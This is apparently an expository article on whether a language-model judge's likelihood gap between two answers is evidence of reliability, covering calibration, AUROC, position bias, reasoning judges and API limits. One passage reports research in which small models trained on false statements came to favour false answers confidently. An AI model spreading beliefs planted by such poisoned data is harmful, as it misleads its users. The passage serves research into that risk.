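# Is a language model's likelihood gap between two answers evidence that its judgment is reliable?

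## What the gap measures and what reliability requires

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. If a user gives it a question with two candidate answers, A and B, and asks for the letter of the better one, it assigns some probability to "A" and some to "B". Researchers call a model in this role a judge. The answers might be two replies to a customer, two solutions to a maths problem, or "acceptable" and "unacceptable" as verdicts on an act. The likelihood gap is the log probability of one answer minus the log probability of the other. Users commonly read it as confidence, so they trust a judgment when the gap is wide and treat it as a toss-up when the gap is narrow. Whether they should depends partly on facts about the judge and partly on what they mean by "reliable".

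This question matters in practice because developers train new models on preference labels that judges produce, and they want to discard the bad labels without paying people to read them all. In *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), the judge withholds its verdict when its probability is too close to 50%. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a cheap judge called JEV keeps its confident verdicts and sends the doubtful cases to a stronger judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. JEV sent on 31% of 1,610 response pairs, and together the two judges were 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the fee. The doubtful cases could also go to a person. Confidence is also useful for combining the votes of several models. *Who can we trust?* (2026) merges the probabilities of several judges into one ranking and gives the more reliable judges more weight.

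In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue that people who use models for judging, filtering data and generating synthetic training data assume the models' confidence is meaningful without verifying it. They reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases and found no information in any of them on whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

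### From token scores to a gap

The last layer of the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A higher logit means a likelier token. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, set out the step that turns these scores into probabilities. If token $k$ has logit $x_k$, its probability is

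$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the softmax function. $T$ is the temperature, which the user can set; training typically uses $T = 1$.

Now set $T$ to 1 and subtract the log-probability of "B" from that of "A". Both have the same denominator, so it cancels:

$$g = \log p_A - \log p_B = x_A - x_B$$

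Hence the gap's other name, the logit difference (some authors also call it the margin). The logarithms are natural ones, which makes the unit the nat. The sign of $g$ gives the judge's choice and its size gives how strongly the judge favours that choice, as Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, put it. To get back to a probability, ignore every token except "A" and "B" and apply the logistic function:

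$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

Each extra nat multiplies the odds on A by about 2.7.

| Gap in nats | Probability on the favoured answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2.2 | 90% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 7 | 99.9% |

Towards the bottom of the table, the probability can barely change any further, while the gap can keep growing, which is one reason to work in nats. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in language models, compares the probability of words such as "acceptable" and "yes" with the probability of "unacceptable" and "no". In 59% of its examples, the "acceptable" side got less than 10%. If a change of wording lowers that side from 1% to 0.1%, the probability moves by less than one percentage point and looks flat on a chart, but the gap moves by 2.3 nats.

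The size of a gap has no fixed meaning. Doubling the temperature halves every gap, so a judgment at 2.2 nats and 90% becomes one at 1.1 nats and 75%, even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. The choice stays the same, and so does the order of the gaps from narrowest to widest. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the gap as the difference in value between two options times a scale factor, and notes that a single choice between two options cannot separate the scale from the strength of the preference. A gap of three nats may therefore reflect a stronger preference in one model than in another.

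### Three claims in one phrase

"The model is confident in A" can mean that the model strongly favours A. It can also mean that the model's judgments are more often correct when the gap is wider, and that the gap here is wide. Or it can mean that a judgment to which the model assigns 99% probability has a 99% chance of being right. Most of the confusion starts when people switch between these meanings without noticing.

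A wide gap means, by definition, that the model strongly favours one answer, but that answer can be false. Keeling and Street doubt that favouring an answer in this way amounts to a belief, because output probabilities attach to tokens and beliefs attach to propositions, but we can use the gaps without settling that question. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, continued training small Qwen models on false statements, such as that the capital of France is Marseille. With enough false statements, the models came to favour the false answer instead of becoming unsure. When at least 90% of the training statements were false, the models gave the false answer more than 55% of the time, and the share of unclear answers barely changed. When all the statements were false, the average logit difference in the final layers reached about 7.3 nats in favour of the false answer.

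Whether wider gaps go with more correct judgments has to be tested. Kumaran and colleagues did this with questions whose answers can be checked, asking Qwen 2.5 7B which of two cities has more people. Over 50,000 pairs, it was right only 61.8% of the time. Yet among pairs with similar population ratios, which should be about equally difficult, answers with wider gaps were more often correct. This need not hold for every judge and task. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a Gemma model comparing search results was almost as confident when wrong (0.964 on average) as when right (0.979).

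The claim that the probability equals the chance of being right is much stronger, and it can be badly wrong. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), answer A won 61% of the comparisons in which the judge's probability for A averaged 0.98.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that there was no reason to expect those two numbers to agree. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a model has to predict the next toss. Always saying "heads" will make it right most often, so a model that has learned to give the best answer will put nearly all its probability on "heads" and be right 60% of the time. Its probability is the chance that it will say "heads", which is different from the chance that the coin will land heads. On this view, much of what researchers call overconfidence comes from readers confusing the two, and the remedy is to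 have the model write out a probability as its answer. The argument seems sound, but it only counts against the claim that the numbers match. A model can put too much probability on every answer and still put more on those it gets right, which is roughly what happened in the city test.

### When a gap counts as evidence

Let $r(g)$ be the share of correct judgments among those with a gap of size $g$. The gap is evidence of reliability if $r(g)$ rises with $g$ on items like those the model is being used to judge. For example, if a judge is right 60% of the time at 1 nat and 80% of the time at 5 nats, its gaps are useful evidence, even though the logistic function would give 73% and 99.3%.

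The condition "on items like those in use" matters. SCOPE mathematically guarantees a limit on the error rate among the verdicts it accepts, however weak the judge is. But the guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the labelled items used to set the threshold and the new items must come from the same pool, so that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. So a rising curve on chat replies is weak evidence that the same judge can be trusted on medical ethics.

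### Calibration and discrimination

There are two standard ways to score confidence against outcomes, and they answer different questions.

Calibration is agreement between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions, each at 0.8: in a calibrated model, 80 of them should be right. Formally, the chance of being right given a confidence of $p$ is $p$, for every $p$. No finite set of judgments lets anyone check every value of $p$, so the usual measure, expected calibration error or ECE, sorts the judgments into bins by confidence (often ten equal ones) and compares averages:

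$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of judgments in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of judgments, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of judgments in bin $m$ that are correct, and $\text{conf}_m$ is the average confidence in that bin. A perfect score is zero.

Discrimination is whether correct judgments tend to get higher confidence than incorrect ones, regardless of the confidence values themselves. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect prediction are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins, with ties counted as half a win. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

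Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts, each at 95% confidence (a gap of about 2.9 nats), and gets seven right. All ten fall in one bin, where accuracy is 0.70 and confidence is 0.95, so the ECE is 0.25. AUROC compares each of the seven right verdicts with each of the three wrong ones. All 21 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. The judge is overconfident, and its gaps can't be used to tell which three verdicts are wrong.

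If the verdicts stayed the same but all ten had 70% confidence, the ECE would drop to zero while AUROC stayed at 0.5. The judge would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidences still wouldn't help identify errors. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) lists this possibility as a key limitation of ECE. If the seven right verdicts instead had 99% confidence and the three wrong ones 96%, AUROC would rise to 1 because every right verdict would outrank every wrong one. The ECE would get slightly worse, at 0.28. Someone who saw only the ECE might discard this judge, even though rejecting verdicts below 97% confidence would remove every error.

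Researchers disagree about which measure to prioritize. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because its confidence scores may rank answers well without being on a probability scale. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) adds that ECE treats a score as a probability of correctness, which a token score need not be. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores the scores' actual values. The choice depends largely on the use. The ranking is enough for keeping the better half of a set of labels, but someone who must promise that at least 90% of the accepted judgments are right needs an estimate of accuracy, either from a calibrated judge or from a labelled sample that shows the accuracy at each gap. For raw gaps, the first thing to check seems to be discrimination, or how well they separate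 right verdicts from wrong ones. One can shrink inflated gaps later with labelled data, but no rescaling can separate verdicts that all have the same gap.

A good score on either measure is specific to the model version tested as well as to the set of items. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) compared saved versions of the same model from different points in its training and identified trivia questions that one version answered correctly and another got wrong. They measured confidence as the probability of generating the answer. For the model Marin 8B, AUROC was 0.886 on all questions and 0.760 on the ones where the versions differed. Some of the apparent self-knowledge was probably confidence tracking which questions are hard for any model. That is still useful for sorting one version's judgments, since the model is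 more likely to get hard questions wrong. It is less useful for predicting whether the relation between gap and accuracy will hold in a new version.

### Right by what standard

All of these measures need someone to mark each judgment right or wrong, and there are three kinds of target to mark it against.

The firmest standard for judging reliability is a verifiable answer. JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges, asks the judge to pick the objectively correct response from each pair of responses to problems in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Where no verifiable answer exists, researchers mostly use human preference, typically the choice of a majority of annotators. Badshah and colleagues count a verdict as correct if and only if it matches the response that humans labeled as better. A judge that does well by one standard can do poorly by the other. JEV, the cheap judge from the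 routing experiment, came within three points of GPT-6 Astra on ordinary preference pairs but trailed it by 12 points on JudgeBench.

The remaining target is the full split of human opinion. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) want a judge to recognise when people divide 50/50, when they lean 80/20, and when the matter is objectively certain, and they object that a majority label erases the minority. The right size for the gap depends on whether the target is the majority label or the split. Suppose 60% of people prefer A. A gap of 0.4 nats in favour of A matches that split, but it is far too small against the majority label, which treats A as the correct answer. A gap of 5 nats fits the majority label but greatly overstates public support for A. The mismatch can be large. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) found that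 a predictor which reproduced human opinion exactly still had an ECE of 0.25 against the majority label.

The split in people's answers also doesn't show which answer is true. Wagner and Abend cite a survey in which about 10% of American adults said the Earth is flat. A judge that put 10% on a flat Earth would match that population, but its figure shouldn't be used as the probability that the Earth is flat.

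## Computing the gap from a judge

Two people can give the same judge the same pair of answers and get quite different gaps. They may read the likelihoods of different tokens, show the answers in a different order, or differ in whether they let the judge reason before it answers. Anyone reporting a gap should therefore also report how they computed it.

### Verdict token or whole answer

One method, the one described so far, compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the point where the judge states its verdict. The other method never asks for a verdict. The user feeds in the question followed by one answer, and adds up the log-probabilities of that answer's tokens, each given everything before it:

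$$\log P(a \mid q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

The user then does the same for the other answer and subtracts. This method is attractive because the two answers never appear together in the model's input, so neither their order nor their labels can affect the result.

The sum measures how likely the text is, which can depend on things other than whether the answer is right. One is length, since every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 10-token answer scores 6.9 nats higher than a 20-token answer, which would be read as 99.9% confidence in the shorter one. *LBR* (2026), a study of recommender systems that score products by the likelihood of their titles, warns that this length bias could push sellers towards unnaturally short titles.

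Common wording also raises an answer's likelihood. "It depends" is a likely reply to almost any question, and a true answer in unusual words can be less likely than a false one in stock phrases. A model may also split its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so the likelihood of each one understates the model's preference for Paris.

The usual repair for length is to divide the sum by the number of tokens. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to a model's outputs, does this and then turns the average back into a probability, which comes to taking the $n$th root of the whole answer's probability:

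$$P_{\text{norm}}(a \mid q) = P(a \mid q)^{1/n}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It removes the advantage in the example above, because both answers now score 0.5. But it gives every token equal weight, which *LBR* identifies as the flaw. Suppose the first token of a long name has a probability of 0.05 and the four tokens that complete the name are near certain. The name's log-probabilities sum to about −3.0 nats and average −0.6. A rival one-token answer with a probability of 0.3 has a sum and an average of −1.2. The model gives the rival six times the probability, but the long name has the higher average because its last four tokens, which carry almost no information, count as much as the first.

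Similarly, *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that in ordinary prose, the average log-probability rose by roughly 0.15 for every ten tokens after about the 20th, so averaging favors longer answers. It is also unclear what to divide by. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), dividing by characters often ranked answers better than dividing by tokens on two commonsense benchmarks, but not in every case.

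For common wording, the standard correction is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It subtracts the log-probability the answer would have without the question:

$$\text{PMI}(a) = \log P(a \mid q) - \log P(a \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

*Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses the bare word "Answer:" as the neutral prompt. If "It depends" has a probability of 2% with or without the question, its PMI is zero. If the question raises the probability of a specific answer from 0.001% to 0.1%, that answer has a PMI of 4.6 nats and ranks higher.

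These corrections can fix some errors while introducing others. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested PMI and division by length on models that answer questions about images. Both improved accuracy when the correct option was shorter and reduced it when the correct option was longer, so average accuracy rose only slightly or fell. Dividing by length should favour longer options, so the bias in these models probably had other sources too.

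The two methods can also give different results within one model. *Punching Above Their Weight* reports that training small models to give the correct label did not reliably improve their ranking of the answer texts. Whole-text scoring works best when the candidates are nearly identical, such as two sentences that differ by one word. For two long replies to a customer, the verdict token is the better default, and the rest of this section assumes it.

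### Pooling the spellings of a verdict

"Yes" and "yes" are different tokens, and so is "Yes" with a space in front. A judge that favours yes will divide its probability among them. The fix is to add up the probabilities within each verdict and only then take logarithms:

$$g = \log \sum_{t \in \text{yes}} p_t - \log \sum_{t \in \text{no}} p_t$$

The moral-reasoning study *Rule vs.Consequence* pools eight tokens in this way, counting each of its four verdict words with and without a capital. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, have three open models mark their own solutions to maths problems. They compute the same sums, then divide the yes total by the combined yes and no totals to get a probability.

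Suppose a judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30, "yes" 0.10 and "No" 0.05. Comparing only the capitalised forms gives a gap of 1.8 nats, and pooling "Yes" with "yes" gives 2.1. But these three tokens account for only 45% of the probability. The rest may have gone to words like "Based" or "The", which start a sentence that gives the verdict later. Rescaling the three probabilities to sum to 1 gives 89% for yes, even though the judge had a 55% chance of starting with some other token. The leftover probability is therefore worth recording for each item. If it is large, the remedy is to change the prompt, for instance by writing the start of the judge's reply so that only the verdict is missing.

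Computing the gap also requires deciding which tokens count as each answer. Gulati and Wunder found that a careless rule that accepts any token starting with "no" matches 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3, including "November". In their experiments, switching to exact matches hardly mattered, changing AUROC by about 0.001 at most. They found a more serious problem when they recomputed every stored score. One file of probabilities was out of date, even though it had passed all their automatic version checks.

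It is also easy to measure the gap at the wrong token position. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, told a fact-checking judge to answer with one of four letters, but the letter was not always the first token. The strongest alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation marks and text fragments, while the other three letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30. This probably means that the judge had settled on what to write and that the gap had little to do with how close the other verdicts had come, although taken at face value it implies odds of more than 26 billion to one.

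### Asking in both orders

Verdict tokens introduce biases that whole-text scoring avoids. Many judges favour whichever answer they see first, or last, and many favour a particular letter. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CalibraEval*, call these position bias and token bias. In the usual layout, A always comes first, so a preference for A could come from either bias. Telling them apart takes four prompts, which combine both orders of the answers with both assignments of the letters.

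Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, ran all four prompts. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna play students with different tastes and choose between two tutors' answers. Across their datasets, the model favored the answer shown first by 0.24 to 0.48 nats and the letter A by 0.13 to 0.23 nats. Two prompts are enough if the goal is only to cancel these biases. If the first answer is labeled A in both prompts and the answers swap positions, each answer benefits from both biases once.

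Badshah and colleagues build their confidence measure, Bidirectional Preference Entropy, on these two prompts. Let $p_{\text{fwd}}$ be the probability of "A" when answer 1 comes first, and $p_{\text{rev}}$ the probability of "B" when answer 1 comes second. Both are probabilities that answer 1 is better. (Forgetting to switch letters in the second prompt is an easy mistake, and it ruins the result.) The measure averages them and takes the entropy:

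$$\bar p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_{\text{fwd}} + p_{\text{rev}}), \qquad s = -\left[\bar p \ln \bar p + (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\right]$$

The entropy $s$ measures doubt. It is largest, at 0.69 nats, when $\bar p$ is 0.5, and falls to zero as $\bar p$ approaches 0 or 1.

A judge might give answer 1 a probability of 0.95 when it comes first and 0.25 when it comes second. The judge favours whichever answer comes first, so its verdict flips with the order. We could average the two probabilities, as above, or average their log-odds and convert the result back to a probability.

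| | Answer 1 shown first | Answer 1 shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of answer 1 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Log-odds of answer 1, in nats | 2.94 | −1.10 | 0.92, or a probability of 0.72 |

The first row gives an entropy of 0.67 nats, close to the maximum. The second row makes the judge look noticeably more confident, though the judge and its readings are the same in both rows.

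The two averages correspond to different ideas of what the order does. If a coin toss decided the order and a verdict was then sampled, the judge would pick answer 1 in 60% of cases. The 0.72 comes from assuming that the first position adds a fixed number of nats to whichever answer occupies it. On that assumption, 2.94 is the judge's real preference plus the bonus and −1.10 is the preference minus the bonus, so the preference is 0.92 nats and the bonus is 2.02. Pride, an earlier debiasing method that Li, Chen and colleagues discuss, relies on much the same assumption about option letters. It treats the bias as multiplying the probabilities, which amounts to adding a constant to the log-odds. Li, Chen and colleagues think the real relationship is more complicated. Their own method uses no human labels and fits a flexible curve that makes a judge's verdicts agree across the swaps as far as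 possible.

The evidence from GPT-6 Luna supports them. If position added a constant, the log-odds from the two orders would correlate almost perfectly. Puech and colleagues found correlations of only 0.65 to 0.72, and all four prompts produced the same winner for just over half of the pairs. Averaging cancels the constant part of the position bias but not the part that varies between comparisons.

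With two orders, averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds always give the same winner, because each favours answer 1 exactly when its two probabilities add up to more than 1. But the two methods can rank judgments differently by confidence. If the 0.95 in the example rises to 0.999, the averaged probability goes from 0.60 to 0.62, while averaging in log-odds takes it from 0.72 to 0.95. A pair on which the judge gives 0.70 in both orders would rank above this one if we average probabilities, and well below it if we average log-odds. Averaging probabilities therefore seems the safer default. When the verdict flips with the order, it never gives either answer more than 75%, however extreme one of the two probabilities is.

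The averaging should also come before any verdict is taken. In the example, the two verdicts alone would tie, and the difference between a strong vote and a weaker one would be lost. Badshah and colleagues compared their measure with one that only counts whether the two verdicts agree, and theirs did better on every dataset and model they tried. Both readings are still worth storing, because a judge that gives 0.60 twice has the same average as one that gives 0.95 and then 0.25, but only the second has a position problem.

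Allowing ties can also reduce the bias. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) showed Gemini 2.5 Flash 336 pairs of translations that human raters had called equal, each in both orders. Forced to choose, it preferred the translation shown first 385 times and the one shown second 287 times. With ties allowed, it chose the first 220 times and the second 199 times, and called 253 ties. However, the share of ties ranged from 12% to 38% across three slightly different wordings of the prompt, so whether such a judge calls a tie depends partly on how the prompt is worded.

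### Judges that reason before answering

In the cases discussed so far, the judge writes its verdict first. Many judges now write out an argument before the verdict, which changes what the probability of the verdict token means.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, studied the probabilities a judge assigns to all its possible verdicts, which they call the judgment distribution. Some of their judges chose between two answers and others gave scores from 1 to 9. If a judge puts 60% on a score of 7 and 40% on a score of 9, the most likely score is 7 but the mean is 7.8. The mean gave more accurate comparisons than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases. Ties explain part of the gain. When Llama 3.1 8B scored each answer separately, the most likely scores were equal for 35% of pairs in one benchmark, and the mean still had an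 accuracy of 69% on those pairs.

They then compared judges that wrote a brief explanation first with judges that answered straight away. In every comparison, the spread of verdicts was smaller after an explanation. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's verdicts fell from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.318 to 0.215.

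The reason is easiest to see in a formula. If $r$ stands for a line of reasoning the judge might write, its overall probability of choosing A is

$$P(A) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(A \mid r)$$

Without reasoning, the verdict token's probability is the judge's immediate estimate. If the judge reasons first, the probability is $P(A \mid r)$, which depends on the one argument $r$ that it happened to write. Suppose 70% of the arguments a judge might write lead it to put 99.9% on A, and the other 30% lead it to put 99.9% on B. Any single argument will then produce a gap of 6.9 nats in favour of one answer, although the judge's overall preference for A is only 70%, or 0.85 nats.

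One could turn off the judge's reasoning to make the gap readable, but that is not much use if the verdicts get much worse. When judges gave scores and Wang, Zhang and Choi took the mean, turning off the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. But smaller judges often did worse without reasoning when they chose between two answers directly. Prometheus 2 7B, a model built for judging, dropped from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat answers.

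Newer judges can put nearly all the probability on one verdict. Xu made a second attempt with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, this time reading the verdict from a structured reply in which a reasoning field came first. Over 279 replies, the probability of the chosen verdict had a median of 1.000 and was never below 0.99998. In 57 of them, the correct label was "conflicting" because the evidence pointed both ways, but the judge had picked a side. "Conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens in any of the 57. A judge that picks a side may still recognise the conflict. When Xu asked two other judges, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, a fresh question about the evidence alone, they recognised that it was two-sided in about two thirds of the cases where they had picked a side.

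*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports the same thing for GPT-4.1-mini. The model's verdicts had probabilities above 0.999 in at least 99.4% of cases, so the probabilities were too uniform for rescaling to help.

Probabilities near 0 or 1 can still be informative. In Gulati and Wunder's experiments, the judges gave their verdict straight after the prompt, and 68% to 96% of scores lay within 0.02 of 0 or 1. Many scores were exact duplicates, but no group of identical scores held more than 173 answers, and the order of the scores still carried information. When Qwen2.5 7B marked its own answers to school maths problems, the probability had an AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.582 for the yes-or-no verdict alone. Rounding to two decimals would have lost much of that information, so it's best to save log-probabilities at full precision and check the gaps in nats before discarding them.

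*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that a popular way of measuring confidence from the tokens of the reasoning mostly measured how long the reasoning was. The method averages token confidence over a sliding window and takes the lowest value. In tests on a model solving 500 maths problems, with 16 attempts at each, that value carried no information about correctness once the researchers accounted for length. Qi and colleagues instead use the content of the reasoning. One of their signals is the share of steps that support the final verdict, so a judge gets a low score if its reasoning favours one answer but its verdict favours the other. Their approach has the practical advantage of needing only the text.

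### Counting repeated verdicts

The more general alternative is to run the judge several times, presenting the answers in each order half the time, and count the verdicts. Each run produces a new argument, so the share of verdicts for A estimates the sum over arguments in the formula above. Dadkhahi and colleagues do this with reasoning judges. They object to taking a plain majority because it treats a 5–4 vote and a 9–0 vote alike.

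Turning votes into a gap needs a small correction, because a unanimous vote would otherwise give an infinite one. Puech and colleagues sampled four verdicts for each of their four prompts and added half a vote to each side:

$$g = \log \frac{n_A + \tfrac{1}{2}}{n_B + \tfrac{1}{2}}$$

With four votes, the gap can take only five values: zero for a tie, 0.85 nats in either direction for a 3–1 vote, and 2.2 nats in either direction for a unanimous vote. The four gaps were aligned to refer to the same answer and averaged, and the average was converted to a probability.

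This estimate is coarse. The probability cannot exceed 0.90, even when all 16 verdicts agree. They agreed for 38% to 41% of the pairs, which all received the same confidence, so the score could not separate near-certain judgments from strong ones. Pooling all the votes into one count would raise the maximum, but reaching 99% would still take 49 unanimous votes. The estimate is also noisy. If a judge would choose A 70% of the time, the share of A verdicts in 16 independent runs has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

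Puech and colleagues had switched off GPT-6 Luna's reasoning. They preferred sampling verdicts to reading token probabilities because a chat model's probabilities may be badly calibrated. That argument seems weak. Without reasoning, and at a temperature of 1, the share of "A" verdicts converges on the probability of the token "A", so sampling gives a noisier estimate of the same number. Sampling is more useful for covering different lines of reasoning when the judge does reason, and it works when the interface returns only text. The temperature should also stay fixed, since lowering it makes the votes more unanimous without making the judge more reliable.

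### What the interfaces return

The provider often settles the choice. According to Qi and colleagues, as of March 2026 no version of Anthropic's Claude returned log-probabilities. OpenAI's reasoning models did not return them when reasoning was on, and GPT-5.4 returned them only with its reasoning effort set to "none".

Of the later GPT-6 models, OpenAI's documentation lists GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra as allowing reasoning to be turned off, but not GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the rule for GPT-5.4 still applies, the first three may return log-probabilities with reasoning off, and the other two can't return them at all. The surest way to find out is to send a request, since OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* says parameter support varies by model, especially among newer reasoning models. The error to expect is "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models,"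 which a developer quotes in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*

Some commercial models return probabilities. Puech and colleagues used TypeSafe AI's Jev partly for that reason, and it cost about three cents per 1,000 questions. Their probabilities were rounded to two decimals, so they had to replace reported zeros with 0.001 before taking logarithms. At that precision, the largest gap between two options with nonzero reported probabilities is about 4.6 nats.

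Anyone who runs an open model can read every logit, but a hosted service may not return log-probabilities. The service Xu had been using for gpt-oss-120b did not, so Xu sent the same prompts to another. The two services gave different verdicts on 22% of the cases, even though neither used random sampling. A gap from one host may therefore belong to a different verdict from the one another host gave, so it is best to take the verdict and the gap from the same call.

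Where log-probabilities are available, they are commonly limited to the most likely tokens, typically the top 20. If the rival verdict is not on the list, its probability could be anything up to that of the 20th token, so the user knows only a lower bound on the gap. For example, if "A" has probability 0.97, the 20th token has 0.0001, and "B" does not appear, the gap is at least 9.2 nats but could be 12 or 25. Treating the missing probability as zero makes the gap infinite, and giving all such items the same value creates ties among the judgments that look most confident. The limit can also exclude rare spellings of a verdict that does appear.

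This may not matter much for a simple yes-or-no judge. Gulati and Wunder recomputed their scores using only the top 20 tokens, and AUROC changed by less than 0.0001. In the worst of their six experiments, both verdicts were missing for 7 of 4,883 answers. By contrast, in Xu's 57 cases the label of interest never appeared in the list. Providers may also withhold other probabilities. A developer in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says that OpenAI has masked the probability of any sampled token that ranked below the top 20, though this is one user's account and not OpenAI's.

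## Testing the gap against human preference labels

We can test whether a judge's likelihood gap is evidence of reliability by running the judge on pairs that people have already labelled and checking whether its choices match the labels more often when the gap is wider. The arithmetic takes minutes, but most misleading results come from the choice of pairs.

### How to run the test

The pairs should come from the intended use, because easy pairs make a judge look better than it is. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 (August 2025) scored several answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. Among answers of similar quality, GPT-5 agreed with the reference scores on which of two answers was better 67.6% of the time, excluding ties. Agreement rose to 88.2% for the same judge when the comparisons also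 included a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. Easy pairs would also make the likelihood gap look like better evidence of reliability than it is, since they tend to produce both wide gaps and correct verdicts.

The precision of the AUROC also depends on the number of labelled pairs. For a judge that is right 75% of the time and whose gaps have an AUROC of 0.70, the 95% margin of error on that AUROC is about ±0.08 with 200 pairs and ±0.025 with 2,000. A few hundred pairs can therefore be enough to show that a gap is informative, but too few to tell which of two similar judges has the more informative gap.

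Human labels also contain mistakes, which move the measured AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of pairs, its gap has a true AUROC of 0.80, and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. The measured AUROC will be about 0.70, because some right verdicts with wide gaps now count as errors. A modest AUROC on preference data may therefore be partly due to label errors.

The evaluator computes the order-averaged gap for each pair and counts the verdict as right if it matches the label. The evaluator then sorts the verdicts by gap size, divides them into five or ten groups of equal size, and calculates each group's accuracy. Groups of equal size work better here than the equal-width probability bins that ECE normally uses, because many judges put nearly every verdict in the top bin. If accuracy climbs from the narrowest gaps to the widest, the gap is informative. A small dip along the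 way means little, because the standard error is four percentage points for a group of 100 pairs with 80% accuracy.

ECE and AUROC each compress this curve into one number, and AUROC can hide the part that matters for a particular job. Suppose someone can afford to check a fraction $m$ of the verdicts and starts with the narrowest gaps. Let $R(m)$ be the share of all errors they catch, and let $\pi$ be the share of verdicts that are wrong. Gulati and Wunder prove that

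$$\int_0^1 R(m)\,dm = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)\,\text{AUROC}$$

If a quarter of the verdicts are wrong and the AUROC is 0.70, the average share of errors caught is 65%, against 50% for checking at random. That average covers every share of verdicts someone might check, so the range from 75% to 80% counts as much as the range from 0 to 5%. Gulati and Wunder compared the yes-or-no probability of a Qwen2.5 judge (September 2024) with a classifier trained on the same model's internal activations. On school maths problems, the AUROCs were too close to tell apart, yet when only 5% of verdicts were checked, the classifier caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. When the share to be checked is known, it helps to report the share of errors caught at that level as well.

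The last step is to compare items of equal difficulty. A gap can predict correctness merely because easy pairs have wide gaps, in which case a cheap measure of difficulty would do the same job. To check, sort the pairs into bands of difficulty and fit a logistic regression:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = a_{\text{band}} + b\,|g|$$

Each band gets its own constant $a$, which accounts for differences in difficulty between bands. If $b$ is still clearly above zero, the gap helps predict whether the judge agrees with the human label, beyond what difficulty alone predicts. The measure of difficulty must come from a source other than the judge, such as how many annotators agreed on the label or how far apart they rated the two answers.

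### A favourable case: perception and memory

Preference data rarely come with a good measure of difficulty, so Kumaran and colleagues built questions whose difficulty they could set exactly. Their models judged which of two patches of visual noise had the higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, or whether a rounded square was more angular or more round.

The theory behind the test comes from neuroscience, where researchers used it to study confidence in animals and people. An observer never sees the true strength of the evidence, $\Delta$, which is positive if it favours one answer and negative if it favours the other. The observer sees only a noisy version of it:

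$$d = \Delta + \varepsilon$$

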